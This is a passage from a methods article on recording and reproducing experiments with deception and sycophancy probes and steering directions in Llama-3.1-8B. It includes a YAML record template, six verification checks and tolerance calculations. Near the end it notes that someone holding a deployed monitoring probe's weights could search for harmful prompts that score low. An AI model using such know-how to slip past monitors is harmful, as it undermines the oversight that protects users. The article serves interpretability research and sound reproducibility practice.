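| Intervention | Tokens | R, S | The transcript only for the readout; prompt and answer for written text |
| Intervention | Strength | R, S | −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 class gaps |
| Intervention | Vector lengths and residual norms | J, S | Open |
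| Intervention | Decoding and readouts | R, S | Greedy, 24 answers per setting; length limit open |
| Intervention | Unsteered values | J, S | Ratings given; yes/no readouts open |
| Intervention | Side effects and controls | J, S | Coherence ratings; no other benchmarks or control directions |
| Files | Code, data and probes | R | Public repository; about 0.5 MB of probes and directions per behaviour |
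| Files | Stored activations and scores per example | R, J | Open |
| Files | Anything withheld, and why | J | Open |

Some of the open fields matter more than others. The start of the layer count is unknown, so "layer 12" could be the output of block 11 or block 12. This should make little difference on the deception data, because the cross-validated AUROC is at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20.

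The penalty's strength is less certain, because λ = 10 corresponds to a C of 0.1 in scikit-learn if the formula sums the losses over the roughly 490 fitting examples, but to about 0.0002 if it averages them.

The missing vector lengths affect the comparison of steering directions. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average example without the behaviour "exactly onto" the average one with it. Only the mean difference can do this. Any other direction can match only the averages' projections onto it, which takes a shorter vector. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.4, the gap between the averages was 45 units along the mean difference and 18 along the logistic direction. The smaller push may be part of why the logistic direction steered weakly.

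The readout's unsteered values would help readers interpret the NIE. On held-out high-stakes data, the NIE ranges from −4.30 to +1.57, a span of 5.87. The readout can only lie between −1 and 1, so the unsteered gap in the NIE's denominator is at most 2/5.87, or about 0.34. Dividing by such a small gap makes modest changes in the readout look large.

Completed fields can reveal a problem with the experiment. In the sycophancy data, the assistant's reply is false in every positive example and true in every negative one, so a probe that detects false statements would score perfectly without using the user's claim. A probe that detects only agreement would also do well. In the fitting data, the reply agrees with the user in all the positive examples and 29% of the negative ones, so this probe would have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic set has a similar share, the five scores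 of 0.802 to 0.879 are close to what such a probe would get. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for this.

### A version for software

A machine-readable record lets a script find the gaps. This one covers the logistic deception probe that averages over tokens.

```yaml
claim: [decodable, transfers]
model:
  id: meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
  revision: null
  precision: 8-bit
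site:
  stream: residual
  layer: 12
  first_layer_number: null
  tokens: assistant_reply
  pooling: mean_of_scores
datasets:
  fitting: {pairs: 306, sha256: in_repository}
splits: {group_by: fact, test_share: 0.2, seed: 42}
fit:
  method: logistic_regression
  penalty: {type: l2, lambda: 10, formula: null}
  intercept: false
  solver: lbfgs
results:
  held_out: {auroc: 1.000, ci95: [1.00, 1.00]}
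  ai_liar: {auroc: 0.974, ci95: [0.93, 1.00]}
  roleplaying: {auroc: 0.706, ci95: [0.67, 0.74]}
intervention: not_applicable
files: {probe: in_repository, activations: null}
```

The value `null` marks an open field, which is different from `not_applicable`. A published record should contain the actual hash or file name instead of `in_repository`, so that the record still works if copied elsewhere.

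A script can reduce the time this takes by writing most of the entries at the end of each run, since they already exist as variables in the code. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for testing seizure detectors, does something similar: each run adds a row to a results file, and authors are told not to edit the scores by hand. People still have to write the claim, the labelling rule and the description of each transfer set. These take some thought, but if a team can't write them quickly, there is probably a problem with the experiment itself.

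A team could also fill in every field without thinking. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) flags an evaluation result as a reproducibility gap if its temperature or maximum number of tokens is missing, with some extra fields for agents. Such a check would miss a wrong or ambiguous entry, such as λ = 10 without a formula. Lin and Liu offer templates for their proposed section and want reviewers to tell real assumptions from boilerplate. This only partly solves the problem, because templates also make boilerplate easier to produce. Most of the fields marked R are better protected, because a wrong entry will usually cause a mismatch when somebody tries to use it.

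### Six checks in order

Public code may not be enough to reproduce an experiment without a record. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested the reproducibility of 30 interpretability projects, 10 by people and 20 by AI agents. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, such as a missing package or an incompatible library version.

That figure overstates how many results were wrong, because the automated evaluator failed an item if any of three runs failed it, and the agents had often fixed their errors later in the same notebook. But one agent's correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 on replication, because the agent had originally used only some of the examples. Human reviewers needed 2.2 hours per project on average.

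Code also leaves out some of what determines a result. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) makes this point about recommender systems, whose behaviour depends on inputs and settings outside the published code. For a probe, these inputs and settings include the model revision and the data files. A good record complements the code, and checking one against the other is easier in small steps.

| Check | Compare | Tolerance | A mismatch points to |
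|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hashes | Data, split, weight and probe files | None | A different version, altered line endings or a damaged download |
| 2. Tokens | IDs and masks for a few prompts per dataset | None | The template, its date, the tokenizer, the start token or padding |
| 3. Activations | Stored vectors at the site and the layers next to it | Numerical error | Layer numbering, normalisation, an adapter or precision |
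| 4. Saved probe | Score of each example, then AUROC | Numerical error | Pooling, scaling, the bias, the sign or the order of labels |
| 5. Refit | Cosine with the saved direction, then AUROC | Variation between repeated fits | The split, penalty, solver or class weights |
| 6. Steering | Unsteered output, then each strength | Numerical error for readouts, sampling error for written text | Units, layers, tokens, sign or decoding |

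A reader should resolve each mismatch before moving on, because it will affect everything after it. The first four checks need no training, and a reader can run the third on ten prompts in a few minutes.

Bajwa and Poesio give a useful starting point for checking tokens. They print an example about Pluto and report that it is 56 tokens long and that the probe reads seven of them. If a reader gets a different count, something in the template or mask is wrong. Equal counts don't prove that the tokens match, so recording the full token IDs is safer. Comparing IDs would also have exposed the extra assistant message in the pooling study.

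When a recomputed activation vector doesn't match the stored one, the way they differ often identifies the cause. If the new vector matches the stored vector from the next layer, the layer numbering is off by one. If it points the same way as the stored vector for its own layer but has a different length, a normalisation step is probably missing or duplicated. Small differences in every entry suggest rounding.

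If the activations match the record but the saved probe's scores don't, the cause is probably the scaling, bias or pooling. An AUROC of 0.294 where the record has 0.706 means the sign or the labels are reversed.

When refitting, it helps to start with the mean difference, which has no penalty or solver. If the mean difference matches and the logistic regression doesn't, the examples are probably right and a fitting setting is wrong. If neither matches, the reader should check the split first.

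The steering sweep should start at strength zero. If the output there already differs from the recorded one, the cause is the prompt, the decoding or the hardware, and changing the strength won't help.

### Setting the tolerance beforehand

A tolerance should be larger than harmless numerical error and smaller than the mistakes it needs to catch. The original team is in the best position to set one, before anyone attempts a rerun. It can process 100 prompts with two batch sizes and, if possible, on two kinds of graphics card, and record the largest value of

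‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖

where h and h' are the two versions of an activation. Suppose that this is 0.5%, while vectors at neighbouring layers differ by at least 12%. A tolerance of 2% then allows for different hardware and still catches a layer that is off by one.

The tolerance for AUROC follows from the error in the scores. If no score changes by more than ε, a positive and a negative example can change order only if their scores are within 2ε of each other. The AUROC therefore can't change by more than the share of such pairs. If 0.3% of pairs are that close, a change of 0.01 isn't due to rounding. On a small set, a single pair can matter. AI Liar has 27 examples in each class, which makes 729 pairs, so one reversal changes the AUROC by 0.0014.

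Bajwa and Poesio expect results on other hardware to fall within their bootstrap intervals, but these intervals are too wide to check a rerun on the same examples. The interval for their best Roleplaying probe runs from 0.67 to 0.74 because it allows for a different sample of test examples. If a rerun on the original examples gave 0.68 instead of 0.706, something would almost certainly be wrong, even though 0.68 is inside the interval. The interval is more useful for comparing the original result with one from new examples of the same kind.

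Written answers vary more between runs, so they need a wider tolerance. Suppose ratings of individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of 24 independent answers then has a standard error of 0.41, and two runs could differ by 1.1 points by chance. The largest change in judged deception that Bajwa and Poesio found on AI Liar was 1.4 points, so repeating their sweep with new answers wouldn't be a very demanding test.

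Readers can also use saved results to check a paper's figures and tables without running a model. The repository planned for *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) has a single command that redraws four figures and a table from stored results and confirms that every byte matches. Regenerating the stored results requires either a separate archive or new runs on models whose outputs vary. A probing team can likewise keep drawing its figures separate from running its model.

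### What to release

The most useful files are usually small. A direction of 4,096 numbers takes 16 kB in 32-bit precision. The record, the prompts with their token IDs, the splits and the score of each example rarely take more than a few megabytes. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, for example, links to the probes' outputs as well as the code.

Activations take more space. For 3,000 examples, one pooled vector per example takes about 25 MB in 16-bit precision at a single layer and about 790 MB across all 32 layers. If that is too much, the team can release every example at the chosen layer and ten examples at the others, which is enough for the activation check but not for repeating the choice of layer. For steering, the team should also release the sweep, the written answers and the judge's ratings.

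Current tools save some of this automatically. For example, steerkit writes each probe to a `.probe.safetensors` file along with the model's name, the layer, the hook name, a hash of the dataset, the scores and a calibrated steering strength. Its list of stored details doesn't include the model's revision. It can also export the direction in GGUF, a format for running models with the program llama.cpp.

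The defaults described in steerkit's *Probes & sweeps* need to go into the record too:

- **Selection.** The tool splits the data by pair and holds out 20%, but by default it also chooses the best layer by the held-out AUROC. The score it saves for that layer is therefore a selection score. In its example with 60 pairs, only 12 are held out, so a useless probe's AUROC would have a standard error of 0.12 even before the search over layers.
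- **Strength.** Directions have length one, so the example's coefficient of 13 means 13 activation units. The tool picks the largest strength that keeps perplexity within 1.5 times the unsteered value, by default on four generic prompts with answers of up to 30 tokens.
- **Saved activations.** The tool reuses activations if the model's name, the site, the pooling and the pairs are the same. The revision isn't part of this key, so after an update to the model the tool could return activations from the old weights without running the new ones.

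### Directions and data that could do harm

Some teams will hesitate to publish a direction that makes a model refuse less or deceive more. With an open model, withholding it offers little protection, because anyone with the weights can compute a similar direction from a few dozen contrast pairs. With a private model, outsiders can't use the direction without access to the activations. The deception directions that Bajwa and Poesio exported also seem to have limited potential for misuse, since they barely changed how deceptive the model's written answers were.

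A company has a stronger case for withholding a probe that it uses to monitor a deployed model. Someone who can run the same model could use the probe's weights to search for harmful prompts that get low scores. The company can give the weights to an auditor and publish the probe's hash with the rest of the record. It can handle hazardous prompts the same way.

Under the NeurIPS guidelines reprinted in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), a team can withhold its code if it provides another reasonable way to reproduce the results, such as access to a hosted model. A team that withholds a file should still list it in the record with its hash, the reason for withholding it, and the name of someone who can grant access.
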